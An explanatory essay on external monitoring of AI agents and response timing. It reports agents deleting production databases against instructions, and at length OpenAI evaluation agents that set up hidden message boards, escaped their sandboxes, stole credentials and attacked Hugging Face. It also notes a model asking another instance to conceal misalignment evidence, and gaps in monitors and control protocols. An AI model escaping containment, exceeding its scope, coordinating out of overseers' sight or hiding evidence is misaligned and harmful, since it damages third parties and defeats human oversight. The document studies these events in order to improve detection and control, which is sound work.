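# Can an outside body catch AI agent incidents as they happen, and stop them?

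## What watching, detecting and blocking an AI agent involve

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by taking a series of actions through software tools. An action is one thing the agent does outside the model, such as running a command, sending a message or changing a file. Programmers leave agents running for hours on large coding tasks, and the companies that develop the models use agents in their own research, including training new models. An incident is an event in which an agent's work goes badly wrong. For example, the agent may delete data that a business depends on, publish private files, or break into a system nobody asked it to touch.

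Watching an agent means receiving the record of what it does. Detecting an incident means recognising from that record that something is wrong, and blocking means keeping an action from taking effect. It is easy to have some of these without the others. For example, an evaluator can read the full record of a run but have no way to halt it, and a rule that holds all deletions for two days prevents accidents without detecting any.

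The developer, which makes the model, can see the most of what its agents do. The deployer, the company or person that runs an agent for their own purposes, can at least see those runs. An outside body is an organisation independent of both. Its options in an incident depend first on how a run unfolds and what records it leaves.

### One run, step by step

On 24 April 2026 an agent at PocketOS, a small software company, deleted the production database, which is the live one customers rely on. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports founder Jer Crane's account that the agent, the coding tool Cursor running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds with a single call to the cloud provider Railway. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026), Crane had set the agent a routine task in the staging environment,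 a practice area separate from the live system. When a credential didn't match, the agent looked for a fix, found an API token (in effect a password for programs) in an unrelated file, and used it.

The model in such a run can reach the database only through a surrounding program, the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and other agents are built around the same loop. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then writes either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. If the model requests a call, the harness executes it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another call, and by then it may have made hundreds of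 calls.

The record of all this is the transcript. Laid out with the kinds of entry that Bolin describes, the PocketOS run would look roughly like this:

| Step | In the run | In the transcript |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | Crane sets a routine task in staging | The user's message, after the standing instructions and the list of tools |
| Written reasoning | The model works on the credential problem | A reasoning entry, in full or as a summary |
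| Action | The agent searches through files | A tool call: the name of the tool, the exact command, an ID |
| Result | The search turns up a token | The output of the command, under the same ID |
| Next action | The agent asks Railway to delete a storage volume | Another tool call, with the volume's identifier in it |

The request to delete appears in the transcript before the deletion happens, because the model has to write the call before the harness can execute it. The gap is usually very short, but any check meant to stop the action at the agent's end has to run within it.

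Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer or act, and it can reveal a plan before any action does. In the reasoning entry, Codex users receive only a summary of this chain of thought and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. When a conversation grows too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a shorter stand-in, so anyone who wants the full transcript has to save the entries as they arrive.

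Even a full transcript of an agent's run can differ from what changed in the world. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript from the outcome. If an agent reports that it booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. In the PocketOS incident, the damage looked worse than it was. According to Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the backups only looked unavailable in the company's interface, and Railway recovered the database.

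### Reviewing afterwards, reviewing live, and blocking

Suppose an agent has found a token it should not use and is about to delete a database. A monitor, usually another AI model that reads transcripts and flags suspicious ones, could act at different moments.

In **after-the-fact review**, the monitor reads the transcript after all or part of the run is over. By then the database is gone, but the owner can still learn from the review what happened, so that someone can restore a backup, cancel the token and look for other runs with the same fault. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* says frontier AI companies review the agents they use internally this way. After the agent has acted, AI monitors flag transcripts, and human reviewers judge the flagged ones and choose a response.

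In **live review**, the monitor reads each entry as it arrives, but the agent doesn't wait for it. The monitor could flag the search for a token before the agent has written any request to delete. If the delete request goes out before somebody stops the run, the database is still lost, though the loss is reported promptly.

A **blocking check** holds the delete request until a program or a person approves it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company's coding agent, Claude Code, has a classifier that checks each tool call before it runs. The classifier is an AI system that sorts calls into acceptable and dangerous. In one case inside Anthropic, the agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software) and to make deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The classifier flagged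 the commands before they ran.

A blocking check works whether or not the agent follows its instructions. In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from the coding platform Replit during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to rule out any change to live systems. Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's posts that the agent deleted the live database anyway, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives. A freeze that exists only as an instruction depends on the agent following it, so it is not a blocking check.

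### The race between the response and the harm

Live review is a race, and what has to be fast is the whole response. Response time runs from the first visible sign of an incident to a stop that works, and it has five parts:

1. *The record arrives.* The entry that shows the agent using a stray token has to reach the monitor. If logs travel in hourly batches, this alone can take an hour.
2. *A monitor reads it* and raises an alert.
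3. *A person judges the alert.* Somebody has to notice it, open the transcript and work out whether the deletion is part of the task.
4. *Someone decides.* The person who understands the alert may have no authority to halt the run, and then has to find someone who does.
5. *The stop takes effect.* Somebody ends the process or cancels the token, and the agent can in fact no longer act.

On the other side of the race stands the point of no return, the moment after which stopping the agent no longer prevents the main harm. The test is then a simple inequality:

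*response time < time from the first visible sign to the point of no return*

Live review can prevent the harm only if this holds. Even then, a monitor may misread the sign and never raise an alert.

Guards of nuclear sites have long used this test. Aragon (2013), in *Physical Protection System Design*, a set of slides from the US weapons laboratory Sandia, calls it the principle of timely detection: the response must take less time than the intruder still needs after the first detection. The slides show how a site can fail by detecting the intruder too late, delaying them too little, or responding too slowly. They also define a critical detection point, the last place on the intruder's path where an alarm still leaves enough time to respond. Sensors beyond it may help an investigation but can't save the material. For an agent, the equivalent is the last transcript entry at which an alert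 would still leave time to stop it. Aragon measures time from the first alarm. Measuring from the first visible sign is stricter, because the time the sign goes unread then counts as part of the response.

In computer security, Winn Schwartau's time-based security requires a barrier to delay an attacker for longer than detection and reaction take combined. In Schwartau's worked example, a very good system detects the attack in 10 seconds. Notifying the staff takes two minutes, getting someone to a place where they can act takes five, and the repair takes two, for a total of 9 minutes and 10 seconds. Schwartau clearly considers the five minutes optimistic, since staff may be at lunch or asleep at home.

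The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a defender who needs 9 minutes and 10 seconds would have been about sixty times too slow. The chance to intervene began somewhat earlier, when the agent went looking for a token, but an agent can get from a search to a delete request very quickly. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's API carried out deletions immediately at the time, with no undo, although the same deletion made from Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour undo period to the API, saying it wanted to put the point of no return "as far away from a single click as possible".

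That change helped the defender more than any faster monitor could have. With 48 hours available, the nine-minute response is easily fast enough, and so is an after-the-fact review that somebody reads the next morning. But the review can still come too late. Schwartau mentions notification times of up to 64 hours, which is the time from 5 p.m. on a Friday to 9 a.m. the following Monday.

Some harms have no single point of no return. An agent that copies out files one at a time does more damage every minute, and stopping it late still protects the files it has not yet copied. Schwartau's question of how much damage can happen during detection and reaction fits such harms better. The test applies to these cases only after someone has said which loss counts as the main harm.

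A blocking check can stop an action before it happens, because the action has to wait for the check's decision. This delays every action the check holds. Apollo Research, an AI safety company that sells a monitor for coding agents, reports in *Announcing Watcher Live* that the standard version added a delay of 6–8% in the company's own coding sessions. The delay is low partly because automatic rules approve or deny 55% of actions without consulting a model. A human approver takes longer and may not review actions carefully. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, and suspects that many click through by reflex.

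So it makes sense to save blocking for the actions that need it, and Apollo Research's way of sorting harms gives much the same results as the test. Sending private data to the public internet can be extremely hard to reverse, so a check has to stop it in advance. If an agent overstates its results in a research task, a delay of a few seconds or minutes doesn't make the harm worse, so there is time to use a slower, more capable monitor. A security flaw in new code can often wait for the ordinary review of the change.

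### Who the outsiders are

Several kinds of organisation could take on some of this work from outside, and they differ most in what they can demand.

A nonprofit evaluator such as METR tests advanced models and assesses the risks of the companies' practices. It needs the developer's agreement to get access. A government institute does similar technical work with the backing of the state. The US example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the center by Rao, Keller and colleagues, examines the difficulties of watching AI systems after release. A regulator enforces law and can have powers that no evaluator has to demand information or order a change. A commercial monitoring firm gets closest to the agent's actions because the customer installs its product, but it works for the customer and on the customer's settings.

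One organisation can fall under two of these headings. Apollo Research sells its monitor and also tests models for developers. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets terms for evaluators who work inside a developer. AI companies should not own or govern these evaluators, no payment may depend on what they find, and they should have no other significant commercial business with the company they evaluate. A firm that sold a developer a significant amount of monitoring would have trouble meeting the last condition if it also evaluated that developer.

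Developers do most of the monitoring of their agents themselves, while outsiders mostly assess models and safeguards, which does not involve following an agent at work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of models that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about capabilities and mitigations. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as testers, and said they had received early versions and final candidates of its model o3. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it access to the model and its raw chain of thought, and answered a questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published text.

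Some outside assessors now examine the agents that companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a periodic inspection, covered such agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Developers have since begun to give evaluators more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team, and OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed OpenAI's agreements but judged them weaker than what its chief executive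 had pledged.

Outsiders today lack the numbers to apply the timing test to a developer. GovAI knows of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published anything about their after-the-fact monitoring, and it considers this too little for outsiders to judge how well the monitoring works. GovAI asks companies to report, among other figures, the time between an attack and its detection. That would cover the early parts of response time, but GovAI does not ask for the time a company then takes to decide on a stop and carry it out.

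## How much time there is to act: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The intrusion into Hugging Face took about two months to build up, counting from the first notes that OpenAI's agents left for one another without permission, whereas PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. OpenAI and Hugging Face have both published accounts with times to the minute. These accounts make the intrusion the best documented agent incident so far, and make it possible to measure fairly exactly how long a defender would have had to act.

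OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, which gives an agent a program with a known security flaw and asks for a working attack. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer cut off from the internet and from the other agents. The agents could still reach Artifactory, a JFrog service that OpenAI hosted so that they could install software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents used Artifactory as a message board and then as a route to the internet. Many of them had tasks that may have no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat, and in July they turned to Hugging Face, hoping to find solutions or clues about the scoring.

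### The timeline

Times are in UTC. Most come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. The time of the last action comes from Hugging Face's timeline, as quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The last column shows how long before or after 04:38 on 11 July each event happened. That is when agents first took secrets from Hugging Face's production systems.

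| When | What happened | Who noticed | Before or after the first theft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 May, 17:06 | An agent posts the first note on the message board | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | 59 days before |
| 26 May, 18:24 | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory | An internal OpenAI team, at about this time | 45 days before |
| 27 June | A security tool flags agents scanning OpenAI's research network | On-call staff, who let the evaluation continue | 2 weeks before |
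| 5 July, 19:50 | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over Artifactory | OpenAI's security staff | 5 days 9 hours before |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again, through the rebuilt service | Nobody | 3 days 5 hours before |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent shares 14 Hugging Face credentials on a new board | Nobody | 19 hours before |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face machine | Hugging Face's tools register signals during the attack, but page nobody | 11 hours after |
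| 13 July, 14:14 | The last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts the agents off | Hugging Face | 2 days 10 hours after |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unknown AI agent | The public | 5 days after |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool flags odd activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's security staff | 8 days 7 hours after |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the evaluation runs | OpenAI | 8 days 13 hours after |
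| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and puts the first containment measures in place | OpenAI and Hugging Face | 9 days after |

The accounts differ on a few dates and times. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, used a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference and wrote that OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 16 July. OpenAI's later written report gives 17 July. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, wrote that OpenAI employees began to see signs of an escape over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, while the report lists a single alert on the 19th. The agents attacked from a test server that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's account,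 they controlled the server from 04:01 on 9 July, but OpenAI dates the first command there to 08:30.

Hugging Face says the attack lasted four and a half days, which includes preparations outside its systems. *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* (Hatagale) puts the time inside those systems at about two and a half days, which fits the table.

OpenAI is the only source on what its staff knew and decided. The outside investigators were two METR staff members and the chief scientist of the research organisation Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings about the agents. The questions they had agreed with OpenAI did not cover the company's safeguards or its response.

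### What OpenAI's staff saw before the attack

The first note came from an agent that needed a file it couldn't reach: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own. Two weeks later the agents were using Artifactory to reach the internet, and an internal team saw both an agent on the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't report what the team did about it, but says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the board or understand what the messages between agents meant.

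Stopping these agents in late May would probably have done more good than stopping them at any later point, because they were still in training. OpenAI found that training had rewarded improvised communication, and that the agents that built the second board in July came from a model trained while the first board was open. By Willison's timeline, OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" model on 11 June, 16 days after agents first reached the internet. This was evidently the model that later led the attack. If OpenAI had closed the board in May, that model would have had no board to learn from.

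On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, a scan for open connection points across the network. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and as a way into the network. They then advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the run.

The responders' mistake was to let the evaluation run after the alert had arrived, a person had investigated it, and the explanation was largely right. They seem to have missed the administrator takeover, which OpenAI reports finding only in July. But they knew that agents from separate sandboxes were talking to each other and probing the company's network, and they knew which evaluation to stop. OpenAI doesn't explain why they let it run. The test asks agents to hack, so the responders may have taken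 a network scan for expected behavior.

But stopping that one run would not have been enough, because the runs that attacked Hugging Face started later. The events of early July show what that would have left undone. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out Artifactory. The next day responders found the takeover, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version online at 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after opening the incident. This quick response also wiped the message board. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog as well.

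Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 that day, and by 00:06 agents were on the internet again. OpenAI had closed the route it knew about, then restarted the same test with agents that were just as inclined to look for another. A stop on 27 June or 5 July would have prevented the attack only if it had lasted until someone understood why the agents kept looking for ways onto the internet.

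The relapse is also a reason not to count on the next incident building up over several weeks, as the 45 days in the table might suggest. The agents took two weeks to get from the first note to the internet in May, but seem to have taken about three hours in July.

OpenAI's technical report says that some of the early signs "could have triggered an earlier response", and the summary OpenAI published the same day says they "should have".

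Almost all of this evidence was inside OpenAI. JFrog heard about a flaw in its product on 6 July, but nothing suggests that it knew about a group of agents working together. An embedded evaluator who was told of the 27 June alert and the decision that followed would have had two weeks to object. An evaluator who tested only finished models would have had nothing to examine, because the model that led the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

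### The weekend of 11 July

By the morning of Friday 10 July, the agents had credentials for Hugging Face accounts. Early on Saturday they used a malicious dataset to extract secrets from Hugging Face's servers, and eleven and a half hours later they ran their first command on one of its machines. OpenAI reports that they then gained administrative control across several clusters (groups of machines managed as one) in less than 13 hours.

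Counted from the first command at 16:07, those 13 hours end at 05:07 on Sunday. Hugging Face's timeline, as noze summarizes it, is faster. The agents had full control of one machine at 19:53 and administrator rights over several clusters at 22:43, 6 hours and 36 minutes after the first command. Hatagale writes that the agents controlled two clusters within one second of using a stolen credential.

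About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 of their actions, 44% of them from Saturday 11 July. Most of these actions failed. Hatagale counts 56 that took data out, about 0.3% of the total, so anyone watching the attack live would have had to find those few among thousands that failed.

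Hugging Face's tools detected the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses a language model to sort security signals and connect related ones. Summaries of the company's later timeline disagree about what went wrong. According to Hatagale, the system connected the signals correctly but didn't give the alert a high priority or page the on-call team. According to noze, nobody saw how the signals fit together while the attack was running. On either account, the alert wasn't treated urgently enough, and it was a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes, "any day of the week".

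The last recorded action came 57 hours and 36 minutes after the first theft, close to Schwartau's 64-hour gap from Friday evening to Monday morning. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June and 19 July also came on weekends, as did the outage of 4 July. Agents work through weekends, so any body that promises live review needs staff on duty then.

At about 01:30 on the Sunday, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process killed them. The shutdown can hardly have been a response to the attack, because OpenAI didn't yet know about the attack. Activity fell considerably, but that afternoon the remaining agents collected production credentials in four cloud regions, and shortly after midnight they downloaded four private code repositories. The agents had pooled what they found, so those still running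 kept the stolen access.

Even a late stop would have helped considerably. If someone had ended every run at 05:07 on Sunday, at the end of OpenAI's 13 hours, Hugging Face would still have lost control of its clusters, but it would have kept its source code, which the agents took almost 20 hours later.

The damage was serious but limited. OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the machines that process datasets. They also took credentials for its databases, private network and staff messaging platform. OpenAI confirms that the agents fully controlled at least one production machine below the level of these workers, while Hatagale reports eleven. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appear to relate to the test and its predecessor, according to the Hugging Face summary that Schneier quotes. Hugging Face found no tampering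 with the models and datasets that its users download. The agents also got into four accounts on four outside services.

Some of this restraint came from the agents. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Forlini said the agents sent every destructive command to the cloud systems as a dry run, which simulates the action without carrying it out. Hatagale adds that Hugging Face's access rules refused the real changes the agents attempted. Defenders can rely on access rules, but they would be unwise to expect the next group of agents to use dry runs.

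### The target knew before the developer

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July, without knowing which model was behind it. On 17 July OpenAI, which was running the agents, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. By then Hugging Face had known about the attack for at least four days.

OpenAI's own monitoring never caught the attack on Hugging Face. The alert of 19 July was about a separate set of actions, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's research systems. While investigating those, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its own incident, and its evidence also contained the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI learned from this, on 20 July, that its agents were responsible.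 Fortune (2026) calls OpenAI's monitoring inadequate, which seems fair, because the attack had been over for a week and even a slow review of the transcripts afterwards could have found it sooner.

Neither company could have handled the incident alone. Hugging Face could lock the agents out, but it didn't know whose they were and couldn't end their runs. OpenAI could end the runs but didn't know there was a reason to. An outside body that received incident reports from both companies might have used that server name to match the reports sooner.

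On 19 July, OpenAI took 5 hours and 34 minutes to stop the first runs, from the alert at 12:03 to 17:37. This is a rare measurement of how long a stop takes. The table compares it with the time available to act at some points in the intrusion.

| Window | Length | Long enough for a response of 5 h 34 min? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the shared credentials to the first theft at Hugging Face | 18 h 57 min | Yes |
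| From the first theft to the first command | 11 h 29 min | Yes |
| From the first command to control of several clusters, by Hugging Face's clock | 6 h 36 min | Barely |
| From OpenAI's alert on 19 July to the theft of secrets from its own systems | 2 h 40 min | No |

Even responding as slowly as it did, OpenAI could have protected Hugging Face if it had started at any of the first three points. Its response was too slow to protect OpenAI itself, where agents read 956 stored secrets while the responders were still investigating.

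The comparison makes the defender look faster than it was, because the 5 hours and 34 minutes are counted from the alert, not from the first visible sign, and only until the stopping began. OpenAI had fully blocked new launches of the test by 20 July. It reported that all work with the family of research models was shut down by 23 July, but then found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

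OpenAI has since set a faster target. Staff should hear about concerning activity within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting it. For the most severe alerts, they must then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An hour, plus the time it takes to halt the runs, would fit well within every window in the table. On 27 June the responders needed a reason to stop the evaluation. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause it unless they could show that the alert was false, provided that a network scan counted as severe.

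### The safeguards that were not running

OpenAI says the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the agents' activity. This is probably true, but some of the safeguards would have helped much more than others.

OpenAI had switched off its cybersecurity classifiers, which block dangerous hacking work, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. If they had been on, they would have marked the agents' output on ExploitGym as unsafe. But ExploitGym's tasks require hacking, so the classifiers would have flagged the assigned work as much as the attack on Hugging Face, and the staff would have learned very little from the alarm.

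The auto-review mode in Codex is more relevant. It is a blocking check in which a second model examines any tool call that needs elevated permissions. In preliminary experiments on transcripts from the incident, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. The evaluation environment included neither auto-review nor the standing instructions that tell Codex to stay within bounds. When OpenAI later added both, along with the rest of the product's harness, to the same test, the tendency to break into other systems fell to less than 1% of its earlier level.

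OpenAI already had monitors reading the models' chains of thought in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. It says the current version of these monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. If the breach began with the first theft, the page would have come before the agents shared the Hugging Face credentials.

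The agents' reasoning was explicit enough for a monitor to flag. One agent wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." Others looked at the board, called the activity unethical and refused to take part, and a monitor could have flagged those refusals too.

Still, OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for, and it had used that knowledge to improve the monitoring it applied in its investigation. A page would also only have started a response. On 27 June, staff had received an alert and understood much of what had caused it.

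The classifiers were switched off because blocking hacking would ruin a test of hacking ability. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only reads, since it doesn't change the result. OpenAI gives no technical reason for the gap in monitoring, saying only that it had concentrated on internal coding work. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

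### When one action does the harm

The agents that attacked Hugging Face took so long because they started with very little. They had to get onto the internet, find credentials, discover flaws and work their way up to administrator rights. Most of what they tried at each stage failed, and every barrier gave an observer more time to act.

The agent at PocketOS faced almost no barriers and completed its deletion in nine seconds. OpenAI's response of 19 July took more than 2,000 times as long. Even the 30 minutes that OpenAI now allows for ruling out a false alarm is 200 times as long as the deletion took.

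The one earlier chance to intervene was the agent's search for a token, and somebody would have had to end the run within a request or two. But coding agents search through files constantly, and few companies would accept a monitor that halted them each time. There was even less opportunity to stop the Replit agent, since it could evidently already change live data. Live review can do very little in cases like these, so the protection has to come from a blocking check or an undo period.

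Parts of the Hugging Face attack happened too fast for any reviewer to step in. At one point, the agents compromised two clusters within a second. The time to act was in the hours and weeks beforehand, while the agents were still collecting what they needed for that step.

The time to act can also disappear when later agents reuse what earlier ones stole. On 19 July, agents from a different research model, in a separate run, found a stolen signing key that earlier agents had left in Artifactory. They used it to gain administrator access again without repeating the work of stealing it.

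## What an outside body must be able to see

Someone who read only the records of the 19 July run would have seen an agent find a signing key in Artifactory and use it. They would also have needed the records of earlier agents, which ran on a different model, to recognise that the key was stolen. An outside body can detect only what appears in the records it receives, and live monitoring requires more records than any evaluator has so far reported receiving.

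### The access that live monitoring needs

An outside body has to receive records continuously, because an inspection can end before an incident starts. METR's inspection of four developers ended eight weeks before the first note appeared on OpenAI's message board. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory. METR had been partly reassured by OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its internal agents and its willingness to share the incidents it found. But OpenAI's monitors didn't cover the evaluations in which the attack was developing. METR did warn in the same text that ordinary pre-release tests can't establish whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because finding out takes deep access to internal systems.

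A feed must also show when it is incomplete. If entries stop arriving, the outside body can't otherwise tell whether the agent has finished or the connection has failed. A simple remedy is to number the entries and send a regular signal while a run is open, so that a gap in the numbers or a missing signal triggers an alert.

Each transcript must include the agent's instructions, raw chain of thought, tool calls and their results. Without the results, a reviewer can't tell which few actions succeeded among thousands of failures. At Hugging Face, most of the agent's actions failed. Without the chain of thought, the reviewer loses the clearest evidence of what the agent was trying to do, such as its remark that it was attacking a third party with a leaked token. Actions alone can look ordinary. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes put exploits in its intermediate submissions, which are a normal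 part of such a task, to learn about the task's hidden tests.

The model's reasoning also has to stay readable. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' controls, that strong tests suggest no tendency towards subversion, that no model attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect reasoning about it. An outsider can't check these claims from a finished product, because three of them concern what happened before or apart from its release.

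The feed has to cover training and testing as well as released products. The Hugging Face attack came from test runs of a research prototype, so even a perfect feed from every OpenAI product would have shown none of it. Apollo Research points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment.

To calculate coverage, the outside body needs a list of everything that is running, because coverage is a share of that total. OpenAI evidently had no reliable list in July, since it missed one version when it shut down the attacking models. An outside body would benefit from comparing the developer's list with records kept for other purposes, such as the schedule that assigns jobs to GPUs.

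Records need identifiers that link agents working together. Most transcripts of the agents that used the message board would have shown only a small event, such as an agent reading or adding a file in a package store. A monitor can connect such events only if each record includes the run's ID, the model version, the person or team that launched the run, and the credentials in use. Even then, it can miss agents that interact only through a shared service, as they did in July, so the records must also identify shared files, accounts and keys. Some of the incidents OpenAI reported to METR involved a model trying to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment (behavior that goes against its developers' intentions). A reviewer needs both transcripts and the link between them to understand such an event.

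Network and system logs show what the computers did, which may differ from what the transcript suggests. The alert of 27 June did not depend on anyone reading a transcript. These logs matter most when an agent has a reason to hide something. According to the summary of an October post in METR's *Updates*, companies should treat their observability tools, the software that records what systems do, as security-critical infrastructure as AIs start to cover up misbehavior. Agents must therefore be unable to edit or delete the logs. In July they had administrator rights over Artifactory, so a log stored only there would have been unreliable.

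Finally, a reviewer needs to know what the agent was supposed to do. In an ExploitGym run, the agent is assigned to carry out an attack, but only inside the sandbox. At PocketOS, deleting a storage volume might have been fine in staging. The outside body needs to know the task, which systems are in bounds, and which credentials the agent has been given, and it needs someone to ask when it is still unsure. An outsider with less context than the responders of 27 June could more easily mistake a real escape for part of the test, or could raise false alarms that the staff learn to ignore.

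### Where the records are

In the PocketOS incident, the model belonged to Anthropic, the harness to Cursor, the files to PocketOS and the deleted storage to Railway. Each company could see part of what happened. How widely the records are scattered depends on who runs the agent and whose model it uses.

| Agent | Transcript | Raw chain of thought | Network and system logs | Who could grant a feed |
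| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used inside the developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, and any outside service the agent touches | Developer alone |
| In the developer's own product | Developer, unless it keeps no copy; often the user too | Developer | Developer or user, depending on whose computer the agent works on | Developer, within its promises to customers |
| Built by a deployer on a developer's model | Deployer; whoever hosts the model sees each request | Whoever hosts the model | Deployer and its suppliers | Deployer for the actions, the model's host for the reasoning |
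| On downloadable weights | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model, and their suppliers | Each operator for its own agents; nobody for all of them |

Agents running inside the developer are the easiest for an outside body to monitor, because one company holds nearly all the information and no customer has to agree. Much of the monitoring is also already in place. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring of training and internal deployment among the company's methods, so an outside body would mostly be asking for access to data that OpenAI's systems already check. Apollo Research argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control may arise in internal use, often long before a release, so these agents are also among the most important to watch.

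An agent such as Codex may work on a user's laptop, but the developer still receives most of the transcript because the model that processes each tool result runs on the developer's servers. The laptop's own logs stay with the user, so the developer may see that a command reported success but be unable to check what it changed.

When a deployer builds an agent on another company's model, an outside body needs consent from both the deployer and the model's developer to see the whole record. The deployer knows the agent's task, permissions and effects, but usually gets only a summary of the model's reasoning, as Codex users do. The developer has the raw chain of thought, but may not know which requests come from the same agent or what the deployer has allowed it to do. If the deployer rents the model through a cloud company, that company may hold the developer's part of the record. A commercial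 monitor installed by the deployer gets the actions and the context, but would need the developer's help to get the raw chain of thought.

When a model's weights can be downloaded, the operator can record all of its reasoning, but no one can supply a feed covering every operator. The developer doesn't know who has downloaded the model and can't see what it does afterwards. A cloud company that rents out the machines can observe traffic and computing load, though it wouldn't normally read what its customers process. A careful business could give an outside body a feed from its own agents, but criminals won't provide one from theirs.

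In that case, the only remaining evidence comes from the targets. Hugging Face detected the July agents and cut them off without knowing whose model they ran on, so its logs would have been just as useful against a model with downloadable weights. But a target sees nothing until the agents arrive, after the weeks of preparation when they would have been easiest to stop. To see these agents at all, an outside body needs incident reports from the companies they attack, in addition to feeds from developers.

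### What embedded evaluators can see today

Until this autumn, evaluators mostly relied on what developers chose to give them. For METR's inspection in February and March, the four companies provided access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and information about how they used and monitored AI. Each company then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, though it didn't redact anything.

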